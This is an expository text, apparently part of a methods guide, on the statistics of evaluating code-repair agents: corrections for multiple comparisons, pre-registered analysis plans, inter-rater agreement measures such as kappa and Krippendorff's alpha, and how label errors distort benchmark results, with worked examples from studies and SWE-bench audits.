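Evaluations of repair agents quickly reach such numbers. Five agents form ten pairs. Testing each pair in three complexity strata takes 30 tests, and doing so for fixes, cost and number of steps takes 90. Even if all five agents were equal on all three measures, an evaluator should expect 4 or 5 significant results. The formula is only approximate here because the tests share agents and bugs and so are not independent, but the expected number of false positives does not depend on independence.

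Unreported comparisons also count toward the number to correct for. Chandrahas highlights the eight gaps between neighbors in a ranking of nine models, but corrects for all 36 pairs, since the ranking implies them all. Before correction, the three smallest gaps (1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points) each have a *p*-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. After correction, all three have a *p*-value of 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

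### Three corrections

Suppose an evaluator has *m* *p*-values and a threshold of *α* = 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction keeps only results with *p* ≤ *α*/*m*, where *α* is the significance threshold and *m* is the number of tests. With *α* = 0.05, this limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) notes that the correction requires no assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

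The Holm procedure gives the same guarantee and never keeps fewer results:

1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with *α*/*m*, the next with *α*/(*m* − 1), and so on, up to *α* for the last.
3. Stop at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. Drop that result and all those after it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false positives but limits the false discovery rate, which is their expected share among the results that the evaluator declares significant.

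1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th with *iα*/*m*.
3. Find the last *p*-value that is at or below its threshold. Keep that result and all those before it, including any that missed their own thresholds.

The choice matters for Liu and colleagues' study of contest bugs, which compared repair rates between bugs grouped by how many kinds of edit their fixes need. The tools repaired 209 of 278 bugs that needed one kind of edit, 90 of 158 that needed two, 66 of 121 that needed three and 32 of 83 that needed four. Liu and colleagues ran a chi-square test on each of the six pairs of groups.

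The *p*-values follow from these counts. For a table with *a* repaired and *b* unrepaired bugs in one group, *c* and *d* in the other, and *n* bugs in total, the chi-square statistic with the usual continuity correction for small samples is

χ² = *n*(|*ad* − *bc*| − *n*/2)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

For two kinds of edit against four, this is 241 × (|90 × 51 − 68 × 32| − 120.5)² / (158 × 83 × 122 × 119) = 6.66, so *p* = 0.0099. The same formula gives 0.78 for two against three, which matches the value that Liu and colleagues print. These are all six results, with the threshold that each procedure sets:

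| Kinds of edit | Gap in points | *p* | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One and four | 36.6 | < 0.00001 | 0.0083, keep | 0.0083, keep | 0.0083, keep |
| One and three | 20.6 | 0.00007 | 0.0083, keep | 0.0100, keep | 0.0167, keep |
| One and two | 18.2 | 0.00013 | 0.0083, keep | 0.0125, keep | 0.0250, keep |
| Two and four | 18.4 | 0.0099 | 0.0083, drop | 0.0167, keep | 0.0333, keep |
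| Three and four | 16.0 | 0.0355 | 0.0083, drop | 0.0250, drop | 0.0417, keep |
| Two and three | 2.4 | 0.78 | 0.0083, drop | 0.0500, drop | 0.0500, drop |

Liu and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons. They call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05 and treat a p-value below 0.005 as stronger evidence. They conclude that bugs needing four kinds of edit are significantly harder than every other group. The finding that bugs needing one kind of edit are the easiest holds under all three procedures, but whether bugs needing four kinds are harder than those needing three depends on the procedure.

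The gap between those two groups may still be real. It is estimated at 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 30 before any correction, so the data are compatible with either a trivial difference or a very large one.

Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Tests of all pairs may not meet that condition, because each group appears in several tests. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works for any kind of dependence, and *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) prefers it to Bonferroni and Holm on the grounds that it is more powerful. This version divides each Benjamini-Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.45 for six tests. On Liu and colleagues' data, it keeps the same four results as Holm.

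### Which tests belong together?

All these procedures require the evaluator to decide which tests form a "family", because *m* is the number of tests in it. Liu and colleagues also compared the same 640 bugs in four groups defined by hunks and lines, which took another six tests. Both sets of tests address their question of how complexity affects repair. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* applies Holm separately to the hypotheses under each research question, and by that rule Liu and colleagues' family has 12 tests.

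With 12 tests, two of the verdicts change, even though the repair results are the same as before. Under Holm's correction, the difference between two and four kinds of edit is no longer significant, because its p-value of 0.0099 exceeds the new threshold of 0.0083. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the difference between three and four kinds is no longer significant, because its p-value of 0.0355 exceeds 0.0333.

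Shi and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but only within each row of their main results table. In each row, they tested three forms of history and the combination of all three against no history, at a threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The table has ten rows for each of three models, so it contains 120 such tests, and we would expect one or two significant results even if history had no effect. Most of their findings for the combination have *p*-values far below any reasonable threshold, but an isolated significant result in one small category deserves less trust.

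### Should evaluators correct at all?

Some statisticians reject these corrections. *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2018) cites a 1998 *British Medical Journal* article titled "What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments". A common objection is that the evidence about agents A and B does not change because somebody also tested C and D. As Liu and colleagues' data show, the verdict on one comparison can depend on how many others a researcher puts in the same family. There is often no clear rule for deciding how many to include.

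Another objection is that corrections hide real differences. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a certain difference at the 0.05 level has only about a 56% chance after a Bonferroni correction for six tests, and about a 35% chance after a correction for 36 tests. Benchmarks of a few hundred bugs often have too little power even without a correction.

Arcuri and Briand report that a growing number of critics consider the 0.05 threshold arbitrary and want researchers simply to publish their *p*-values. They argue that knowing which side of the threshold a result falls on is of little help to someone who has to choose between two techniques. If the techniques cost about the same, Arcuri and Briand would choose the one that performed better, whatever the *p*-value. By this reasoning, a correction that only moves the threshold would not change the choice either. However, *Research Methodologies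 for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* lists correcting for multiple comparisons among the practices that Arcuri and Briand's guide recommends.

The argument is persuasive for a company that must choose an agent this week, but weaker for a published claim that one agent is better, because readers often see only the comparisons that came out well. Reporting effect sizes instead of *p*-values does not remove this problem. Suppose an evaluator runs ten equally good agents once each, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. On average, the best of the ten will score about 2.3 points above its true level by luck, and the evaluator will report this luck as the winner's advantage.

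A reasonable compromise is to publish every comparison with its effect size, confidence interval and uncorrected *p*-value, and to apply the Holm correction to those that support the main claims. Readers who prefer another correction can apply it to the published *p*-values. Benjamini-Hochberg is better suited to searching many strata or settings for results to retest, where a few false positives do little harm.

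### Choosing the comparisons in advance

An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by writing an analysis plan before running the agents. In the plan, the evaluator chooses one main comparison, such as A against B on all 200 bugs by resolved rate, with an exact McNemar test at the 0.05 level. A single planned test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The evaluator then lists a few secondary comparisons, such as the same test in each stratum, and states how they will be corrected. Any other analysis is exploratory, and the evaluator should label it that way in the report.

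The same *p*-value can therefore support a stronger or weaker claim depending on which comparisons were planned. If Liu and colleagues had planned only the comparison between bugs with three kinds of edit and bugs with four, *p* = 0.0355 would have been significant without correction. But they tested six pairs because the groups existed, so the result is only suggestive.

Planning also encourages evaluators to ask fewer, better questions. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether repair gets harder as fixes need more kinds of edit. A single test for a trend across the four groups answers that, and on their counts it gives a *p*-value below one in a billion. The test doesn't establish a real difference between each group and the next, but their general conclusion doesn't depend on that.

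A plan only helps if readers can check it, so the evaluator should publish a dated version before the first run. The evaluator can still change the plan later. For example, if an audit finds 20 defective tasks halfway through, the evaluator should drop them, explain why, and report the result with and without them.

### How often do benchmark papers test their results?

Most papers that introduce benchmarks for language models have no significance tests to correct for multiple comparisons. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 such papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that tested for significance may be lower, because the 16.0% includes papers with error bars but no test.

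The figure is approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement across all the questions was only moderate on the 46 papers that two people reviewed independently. Just 5.7% of the papers are about code generation, so the share could differ for repair benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that reported differences are not all noise just because the analysis is missing. Some are too large for chance to explain, and readers can run the tests themselves where authors have published a verdict for each task.

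Poor statistical reporting in software engineering predates language models. Arcuri and Briand examined 16 papers from 2009 that used randomized algorithms. Half included results from a single run, five used statistical analysis, and none reported a standardized effect size.

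## Do the people who label the bugs agree?

Two raters usually agree on whether a report describes a bug. They disagree more often about what type of bug it is and whether a patch repairs the cause or only hides the symptom.

Evaluations of repair agents use four kinds of label that can depend on somebody's judgment:

- whether a report describes a bug at all, or asks for something new
- what type of bug it is, such as a missing check or a wrong value
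- how complex it is, if the evaluator uses estimated repair times (counting the hunks in a fix takes no judgment)
- whether a patch is correct

### Labelling everything twice

The usual way to test a label is to have at least two people assign it separately. They need a written guide that defines each label and settles common borderline cases. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) used such a guide to sort reports from Java projects. Under their rules, a null pointer crash is a bug, but a request for different log messages is an improvement.

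The next step is a pilot, in which the raters label a small sample, compare their answers and rewrite the rules that caused disagreement. *OpenCBS* (2022), which describes a benchmark of COBOL bugs, reports that kappa rose from 0.32 in the first round of labelling to 0.92 in the last. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.) A pilot is even more useful if the categories don't exist yet. In *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025), two raters drew up categories from the same defects. One ended with 20 categories and the other with 12, and only 11 were in both lists.

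In the main round, raters should not see each other's labels, and people who judge patches should not know which agent wrote them. Checking an existing label differs from labelling from scratch. In *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of defects at one company, a joint review that included people who had produced the labels confirmed 91% of the failure types. A manager who had no part in the work then relabelled 55 of the defects blind and matched 85% of the labels.

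The evaluator should calculate agreement before the raters discuss anything, because they will agree on nearly every bug afterwards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed most of this procedure in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* to find out why repair agents fail. Two annotators studied 50 failed attempts and wrote a guide with nine categories. A team of four then labelled 150 cases, with two people working independently on each, and reached kappas of 0.72 to 0.77. The two stages took about 720 hours of work.

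### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, *P*ₒ, is the share of bugs that two raters label the same way. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two raters who labelled bugs "simple" or "complex" by tossing coins would agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. It equals the share of bugs the first rater gave a label times the share the second rater gave it, summed over all labels.

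Here are two invented sets of 100 bugs, each with 85% raw agreement:

| | Even classes | Skewed classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both raters say simple | 43 | 80 |
| Both say complex | 42 | 5 |
| A says simple, B says complex | 8 | 8 |
| A says complex, B says simple | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.31 |

In the first set, A calls 51 bugs simple and B calls 50 simple, so

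*P*ₑ = 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.50 and *κ* = (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

In the second, A calls 88 simple and B 87, so

*P*ₑ = 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.781 and *κ* = (0.85 − 0.781) / 0.219 = 0.31.

This is the prevalence effect. When one label is very common, two raters who mostly use it would often agree even without looking at the bugs, so the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa. Having many labels has the opposite effect. The blind manager in *Learning from Past Mistakes* also had 85% raw agreement, but the kappa was 0.84 because chance agreement across so many failure types was only about 10%.

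### Is the low kappa unfair?

The raters in the second set disagree on no more bugs than those in the first, but their disagreements matter more. At least one rater called 20 of those bugs complex, and both did so for only 5, so an evaluator who wanted to compare agents on complex bugs could not say with any confidence which bugs those were. The kappa of 0.31 reflects this problem, which the 85% agreement hides. Some researchers still regard the prevalence effect as a defect in kappa, because the number of disagreements is no higher than in the first set.

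Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative. It keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, if *q* is the average share of bugs that the raters give one of them, then

*P*ₑ = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

For the even classes, AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. For the skewed ones, *q* = 0.875 and *P*ₑ = 0.219, so AC1 is 0.81.

Supporters of AC1 argue that raters guess only on the bugs they find hard, so kappa subtracts far too much for chance agreement when most of the bugs are easy. Critics object that AC1 can be high even for raters who cannot tell the classes apart. The skewed example supports this objection. If A and B picked 88 and 87 bugs at random to call simple, they would agree on about 78% of the bugs. Their kappa would be zero, as it should be, but their AC1 would be 0.72.

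The argument predates AC1. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, compare kappa with a coefficient called *S*, which assumes that raters who guess would use every label equally often. *S* is 0.70 for both invented sets. El Emam and Wieczorek prefer kappa because people who inspect code tend to favor certain labels.

No single coefficient is enough to show how well raters agree, since each depends on an assumption about how people guess. An evaluator can avoid the dispute over which one to use by publishing the table of counts along with raw agreement and kappa. Readers can then see how often the raters agreed on the rare label and calculate AC1 if they prefer it.

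### Ordered labels and larger teams

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That is wrong for ordered labels such as repair times, where confusing "under 15 minutes" with "15 minutes to an hour" matters less than confusing it with "more than four hours". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

*κ*(weighted) = 1 − (average distance between the two labels) / (average distance expected by chance).

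Suppose two raters sort 100 bugs into simple, medium and complex. They agree that 30 are simple, 30 are medium and 20 are complex. They differ by one level on 18 bugs (5 each way between simple and medium, 4 each way between medium and complex) and by two levels on 2 (one each way). Ordinary kappa is 0.70. Weighted kappa is 0.74 if a two-level gap counts twice as much as a one-level gap, and 0.78 if it counts four times as much. The evaluator should therefore choose the weights before seeing the labels.

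Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more. For Fleiss' kappa, observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who agree on each item, averaged over the items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label, pooled across all raters. Different people can rate different bugs. Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026) points out that when the same people rate everything, a variant called Conger's kappa fits the design better.

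Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters, ordered or unordered labels, and missing answers. It is the natural choice when raters skip some bugs or may answer "I don't know".

### Better than guessing is a low bar

A kappa from a small sample can be far from the value that a larger sample would give. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.46 for language models that rated the severity of 18 defects. The 95% bootstrap confidence interval runs from 0.008 to 0.811, so the models' agreement might have been barely better than chance or very consistent.

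Skewed classes lower kappa and also make it less precise. For the invented sets of 100 bugs, the standard formula gives a confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.84 with even classes and 0.05 to 0.58 with skewed ones.

Many studies print no interval and instead test whether kappa could be zero. Martinez and Monperrus (2013), in *Mining Software Repair Models for Reasoning on the Search Space*, did this with 144 code changes, each a single edit to a program's syntax tree. Three raters judged whether each change fixed a bug. They agreed unanimously on 96 changes, of which 74 were bug fixes and 22 were not. On 45 others, two of the three agreed. The last 3 apparently got three different answers, since "I don't know" was allowed. One pair in three agrees when the vote is two to one, so the average agreement between pairs is

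(96 × 1 + 45 × ⅓ + 3 × 0) / 144 = 0.77.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.517. Martinez and Monperrus rejected the hypothesis that it was zero and concluded that the agreement was not due to chance.

That is true, but it shows little. With three raters and 144 changes, a kappa of about 0.1 would already be significantly above zero, and labels that poor would be unfit for a benchmark. The size of kappa matters more, and the published counts imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.62. Martinez and Monperrus also call the raw agreement of 0.77 "substantial", but that word comes from Landis and Koch's scale for kappa, on which a kappa of 0.517 is only "moderate".

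The disagreement affects the study's main result. Of these small changes, 51% count as bug fixes under a unanimous vote and 66% under a majority vote.

### Is it a bug?

Whether a report describes a bug should be the easiest label to assign, and raters who share a guide agree on it. In *An Exploratory Characterization of Bugs in COVID-19 Software Projects* (2020), two raters separated bug reports from other reports with 96.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.9.

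Researchers agree much less with the labels that a project's own users and developers chose. Herzig and colleagues reviewed 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects and decided that 33.8% of those filed as bugs were something else, such as improvements, new features or corrections to documentation. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) covers 11,295 reports that were filed as bugs and linked to code changes. In the median project, 42.3% were not bugs, and even in the best project about a fifth were not. *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020) reports that most of the errors are improvements filed as bugs.

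In the study by Herzig and colleagues, one author classified all the reports, and a second reclassified only the 3,093 that the first considered misfiled. The second author did not know the new labels but could tell that the first had rejected the old ones. The two disagreed on 340 of these reports. Herzig and colleagues report 94% agreement, but these figures give 89%. Nobody checked the reports that the first author had accepted, so Herzig and colleagues treat their error rates as a lower bound.

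The 33.8% also depends on Herzig and colleagues' rules for what counts as a bug. One user filed a bug because Jackrabbit, a system for storing content, could use huge amounts of memory with an Oracle database. Herzig and colleagues classify it as an improvement, reasoning that the program had no defect and only needed a better algorithm. Someone whose server had run out of memory might well call that a bug. Two people sorting 215 changes to Linux also had trouble telling corrected faults from improvements to working code, which accounted for 21 of their 23 disagreements in the table that Shape of Code reprints.

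An evaluator who uses the projects' own tags to pick bugs from SWE-bench will get errors of this kind. The error rate may differ, because these studies covered other projects and older issue trackers.

### What type of bug is it?

The best-known scheme for bug types is Orthogonal Defect Classification, which IBM published in 1992. It describes each bug by several attributes, including its type, which depends on how the bug was fixed, and its impact on the customer.

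El Emam and Wieczorek tested a modified list of defect types on a German software project, where two pairs of inspectors classified the defects they found. One pair classified 99 defects with a kappa of 0.66, and the other classified 41 with a kappa of 0.82. The first pair often confused "data" with "assignment", and merging those two types raised their kappa to 0.73. But merging labels never lowers raw agreement, so an evaluator should merge them only if the lost distinction doesn't matter.

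These inspectors knew the project and could see the code. Hernández-González, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Two datasets of defect reports labeled by a crowd of annotators*, gave five people only the text of each report and asked them to choose its impact from 13 options. One annotator labeled 375 of the 675 Mozilla reports "reliability", while another gave 130 that label. Shape of Code calculated the agreement on both datasets. The confidence intervals for kappa were 0.28 to 0.33 for Mozilla and 0.26 to 0.29 for 962 reports from another project. These intervals are narrow, so sampling error does not explain the poor agreement.

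People can still disagree about how to classify bugs after training. In *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* (2006), Falessi and Cantone gave 112 students six hours of lessons and then had them classify 24 defects planted in short pieces of code. On average, 69% of the students chose the most common answer for a defect, with 83% doing so for missing or wrong checks and 48% for faulty algorithms. Two students picked at random gave different answers 43% of the time. The students were beginners, so professionals might agree more often.

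Agreement can also vary between types of label within one study, so a single overall kappa can hide weak agreement on one of them. In *Memory and Resource Leak Defects and their Repairs in Java Projects* (2018), two raters had a kappa of 0.86 on the kind of resource that leaked, 0.69 on the type of defect and 0.57 on the type of repair.

Raters who invented a scheme may also agree more with each other than with outsiders. In the COVID-19 study, the two authors sorted bugs into their own categories with a kappa of 0.93. An outside rater who classified 250 of the reports had kappas of only 0.65 and 0.68 with them. The outside rater's figures are a better guide to what another team would get from the same written definitions.

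### Is the patch correct?

*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of this label. In it, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches by eight older repair tools. Five developers compared each patch with the project's own fix and either said whether the two were equivalent or answered "I don't know."

All five developers gave the same answer for 118 of the 189 patches (62%), calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct. A majority gave the same answer for 187. The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.691, and Krippendorff's alpha, calculated without the "I don't know" answers, was 0.734.

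Some of the disagreement was carelessness. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had voted against the majority and asked them to recheck the patch, without mentioning that they had been outvoted. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. The other three had reasons for their answers, such as a small difference in behaviour that others might ignore. So a second look can remove some disagreements, but not those about what counts as equivalent.

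Le and colleagues also compared the developers' majority answers with labels published by the creators of repair tools. The two sets matched for 166 of 187 patches (89%), with a kappa of 0.697. Of the 21 mismatches, nine were patches that the creators had marked as unknown, ten were patches that the creators called correct and the developers rejected, and two were the reverse. A split between ten and two, or one more uneven, would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the creators were probably more generous than the developers. They were not necessarily favoring their own tools, because they had labelled competitors' patches too.

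In their 2026 study of security bugs, Wang, Basque and colleagues asked the harder question of whether a patch repairs the root cause or only a symptom. Their raters were eight graduate students with security research experience, and three of them assessed each bug. Before judging a patch, the raters ran the input that crashed the program and worked out the root cause themselves. Each then labelled the patch independently and wrote a justification.

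Pairs of raters agreed on 81% of the patches by Codex and 86% of those by Kumushi, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.57 and 0.62. Wang, Basque and colleagues attribute the low kappas to prevalence rather than disagreement between raters, since 75% and 83% of the labels were "root-cause fix". Prevalence does lower kappa, but the main reason for having people read the patches was to find symptom fixes, and the same percentages imply that when one rater called a patch a symptom fix, another agreed only about 60% of the time.

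Even these kappas may be slightly too high. With two labels, a prevalence of 0.75 and raw agreement of 0.81 give a kappa of 0.49, not the published 0.57. The other prevalence and agreement figures give 0.50, not 0.62. The published values fit much better if the calculation included all 161 bugs that either agent had patched and counted a missing patch as a third label, on which the raters could not disagree.

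*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a similar kappa, 0.63, for raters who judged whether suspected hidden failures in agents' work were real, partly real or false alarms.

### Raters can share a mistake

If two raters disagree about a bug and only one answer is right, at least one of them is wrong. In each of the two invented sets of 100 bugs, the 15 disagreements therefore mean that at least 15 of the 200 labels are wrong, so the raters' average accuracy is at most 92.5%. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two raters who make the same mistake on every bug have a kappa of 1.

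People who label bugs from the same materials can easily make the same mistakes. In *HaPy-Bug* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025), three programmers labelled every changed line in 793 Python bug fixes as part of the fix, a test, documentation or something else. Fleiss' kappa was 0.83, the highest for any team of three or more discussed here. But a simple program had filled in the labels first, and the programmers only corrected those they thought wrong. In the typical fix, they changed the labels on 6% of the lines or fewer. If all three overlooked the same error by the program, it counted as agreement. They also met every week to discuss difficult cases, so their answers were not fully independent. Many of the lines were also easy to label. In the largest group of fixes, 55% of the lines were in tests, which the program could usually recognise from the file's location.

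The wording of a question can mislead all the labelers in the same way. The 35 developers judged whether a patch was equivalent to the project's own fix. If they had been asked that about CodeStory's Matplotlib patch, which drops the canvas that Matplotlib's developers kept, they might all have answered no, even though the bug report doesn't rule the patch out.

Raters can also miss the same problems. Three engineers screened each task for SWE-bench Verified, and they passed the 82 that OpenAI later judged seriously flawed.

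Evidence from outside the group can expose such mistakes. Le and colleagues ran two programs that generate tests and compare a patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix. One program exposed a faulty patch that the creators of a repair tool had labelled correct. But together the programs caught only 51 of the 152 patches that most of the developers labelling them had judged incorrect, so they can't replace human labels, though they can correct some.

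## When are the labels good enough to trust the results?

Labels are good enough when correcting their likely errors would not change the conclusion. This depends on the conclusion as well as the labels, so no single kappa threshold works for every study.

### How a real difference shrinks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 simple bugs and 100 complex ones, and an agent fixes 80% of the simple bugs and 40% of the complex ones. The raters misfile 15 bugs from each group, regardless of whether the agent fixed them. The group labelled "simple" now holds 85 simple bugs and 15 complex ones, and the reverse is true of the other group. The observed repair rates are

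simple: 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 40% = 74%,

complex: 0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 80% = 46%.

The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 28, and an evaluator would need more than twice as many bugs to detect it. In general, if a share *e*₁ of the bugs labelled simple are really complex, and a share *e*₂ of those labelled complex are really simple, then

observed gap = true gap × (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂).

Mislabeling shrinks the observed gap much more when one group is small. If there are 180 simple bugs and 20 complex ones, and 15% of each are mislabeled, the group labeled complex contains 27 simple bugs and only 17 complex ones. The observed rates are then 79% for bugs labeled simple and 65% for those labeled complex, a gap of about 15 points.

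Random mislabeling cannot create a gap between the groups, but it can reverse which agent appears better within one of them. Suppose agent A leads agent B by 10 points on simple bugs and trails by 30 on complex ones. If the two groups are equal in size and raters mislabel 30% of each, A's expected lead on bugs labeled simple is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 points.

### When the label depends on the result

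Labeling errors that depend on the agent's result can create a gap in fix rates where none exists. Suppose the agent fixes 60 of 100 simple bugs and 60 of 100 complex ones. A rater who has seen the results moves 15% of the unfixed simple bugs (6) to "complex", because they look hard, and 15% of the fixed complex bugs (9) to "simple". The agent now appears to fix 69 of 103 simple bugs (67%) and 51 of 97 complex ones (53%), a statistically significant gap of 14 points (*p* = 0.04).

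Two raters who have both seen the results may be biased in the same direction, and kappa does not detect bias that they share. The evaluator has to prevent it by hiding the results from the raters.

### What the usual thresholds are worth

The most common scale for interpreting kappa comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called values of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, is stricter. He recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs are also conventions, and he advises setting the standard by how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

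The example with two equal groups gives the thresholds a more concrete meaning. Two raters who each misfile 15% of the bugs independently will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is 0.49. Either rater's labels preserve 70% of the true gap, and 0.70 is the square root of 0.49. The same relationship holds for other error rates, as long as the groups are equal and the raters' errors are independent and equally common:

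| Kappa between raters | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff | A 40-point gap appears as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.49 | Moderate | Too low | 28 points |
| 0.61 | Substantial | Too low | 31 points |
| 0.667 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions | 33 points |
| 0.80 | Substantial | Reliable | 36 points |

If the raters share mistakes, kappa is too flattering and less of the gap survives than the table shows.

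A kappa of 0.49 would be enough to show that this agent does better on simple bugs, because 28 points is still a large gap. But the agent's success rate on complex bugs would come out as 46% instead of 40%, which is too inaccurate to report. Claims about rare labels need even better raters. Suppose 5% of an agent's accepted patches are wrong, and a rater catches all of them but also rejects 5% of the correct ones. The rater is right about 95% of the patches, yet reports that almost 10% are wrong, nearly twice the true figure.

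### Settling disagreements

A majority vote is quick and easy to repeat. If three raters each misfile 15% of the bugs independently, their majority misfiles only 6%, and the 40-point gap appears as 35 points. But voting can't remove shared mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes how two researchers rechecked labels from OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench. They reviewed 981 tasks where all three annotators had agreed about the tests and removed 148, mostly because the annotators had approved tests that require an exact error message the task never gives.

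Discussion resolves disagreements between raters best when someone has overlooked a fact. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Google in which three raters judged 115 patches against a written list of requirements for each bug. The raters disagreed on 34 patches. In 15 of these cases, someone had missed a requirement, which discussion can fix. Another 17 involved an unclear requirement or disagreement over whether to accept unnecessary changes, which need a better rule. In a pilot with 52 patches, raters who each wrote their own requirements had a kappa of 0.31, while pairs who used the same list reached 0.53 to 0.84.

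A senior adjudicator applies one standard to every dispute, but the hardest labels then depend on one person's opinion. This matters little if there are few disputes. In *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), two annotators judged whether the developers' change matched the bug report in 2,738 tasks. Their kappa was 0.91, and a third person settled their disagreements. If kappa were 0.5, the adjudicator could decide the study's result. It helps if adjudicators show their evidence, as the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro for Dan and colleagues did when they cited the relevant line for each decision.

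Some disputes about whether a test is fair have no right answer. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one from MONAI, a medical imaging library. A user reported that a function added a dimension to arrays that have none. The hidden test also calls the function with the plain integer 5, so a patch that repairs only arrays fails. The user complained about arrays, but also identified the underlying cause and demonstrated it with an integer. Two models gave different verdicts on whether the test was fair, and a vote would not make the report clearer. The accurate label is "uncertain", and the analysis has to allow for that.

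### Rerunning the analysis

Whichever method the evaluator uses, the raters' original labels are worth keeping, because they show how far the result depends on the disputed bugs. Suppose two raters agree that 85 bugs are simple and 85 are complex, and disagree about 30 others, of which the agent fixed 18. The evaluator can leave out the disputed bugs, then assign them in the ways that make the gap as large and as small as possible:

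| Disputed bugs | Simple bugs fixed | Complex bugs fixed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 66 of 85 (78%) | 37 of 85 (44%) | 34 points |
| Fixed ones called simple, the rest complex | 84 of 103 (82%) | 37 of 97 (38%) | 43 points |
| Fixed ones called complex, the rest simple | 66 of 97 (68%) | 55 of 103 (53%) | 15 points |

The agent does better on simple bugs under every label assignment, and even the smallest gap is statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). Under at least one assignment, however, the gap is 30 points or less, so the results do not support a claim that it exceeds 30 points.

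The two extremes are deliberately unrealistic, since real disputes are unlikely to all be resolved the same way. If a claim fails only at an extreme, the evaluator can label the disputed bugs at random a few thousand times and report how often the claim holds. The result for unanimous labels may not reflect the agent's typical performance, because bugs that everyone labels alike tend to be the clear cases. None of these reruns accounts for bugs that both raters mislabelled.

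When tasks are labelled as defective or sound, the evaluator can compare the agents with and without the suspect tasks. Wang, Xu and He found 68 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the developers' change did not match the bug report. Removing them changed the rank of 84 of 131 agents, mostly by one or two places. Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with defects, because removing any 68 tasks would reorder closely matched agents.

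### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts to solve them. Two parallel reviews of those 286 tasks then provided the basis for the estimate. In one, investigator agents with access to the repository examined each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%).

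Both percentages count the other 445 tasks as sound, although neither review looked at them. The engineers' figure would rise to 37% if 5% of those tasks were broken, and to 40% if 10% were. Checking a random sample of the unflagged tasks would have provided an estimate of how many are broken. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models read all 731 tasks. Both models flagged 35% of the tasks for overly strict tests alone, but nobody has measured how often they wrongly flag sound tasks on this benchmark.

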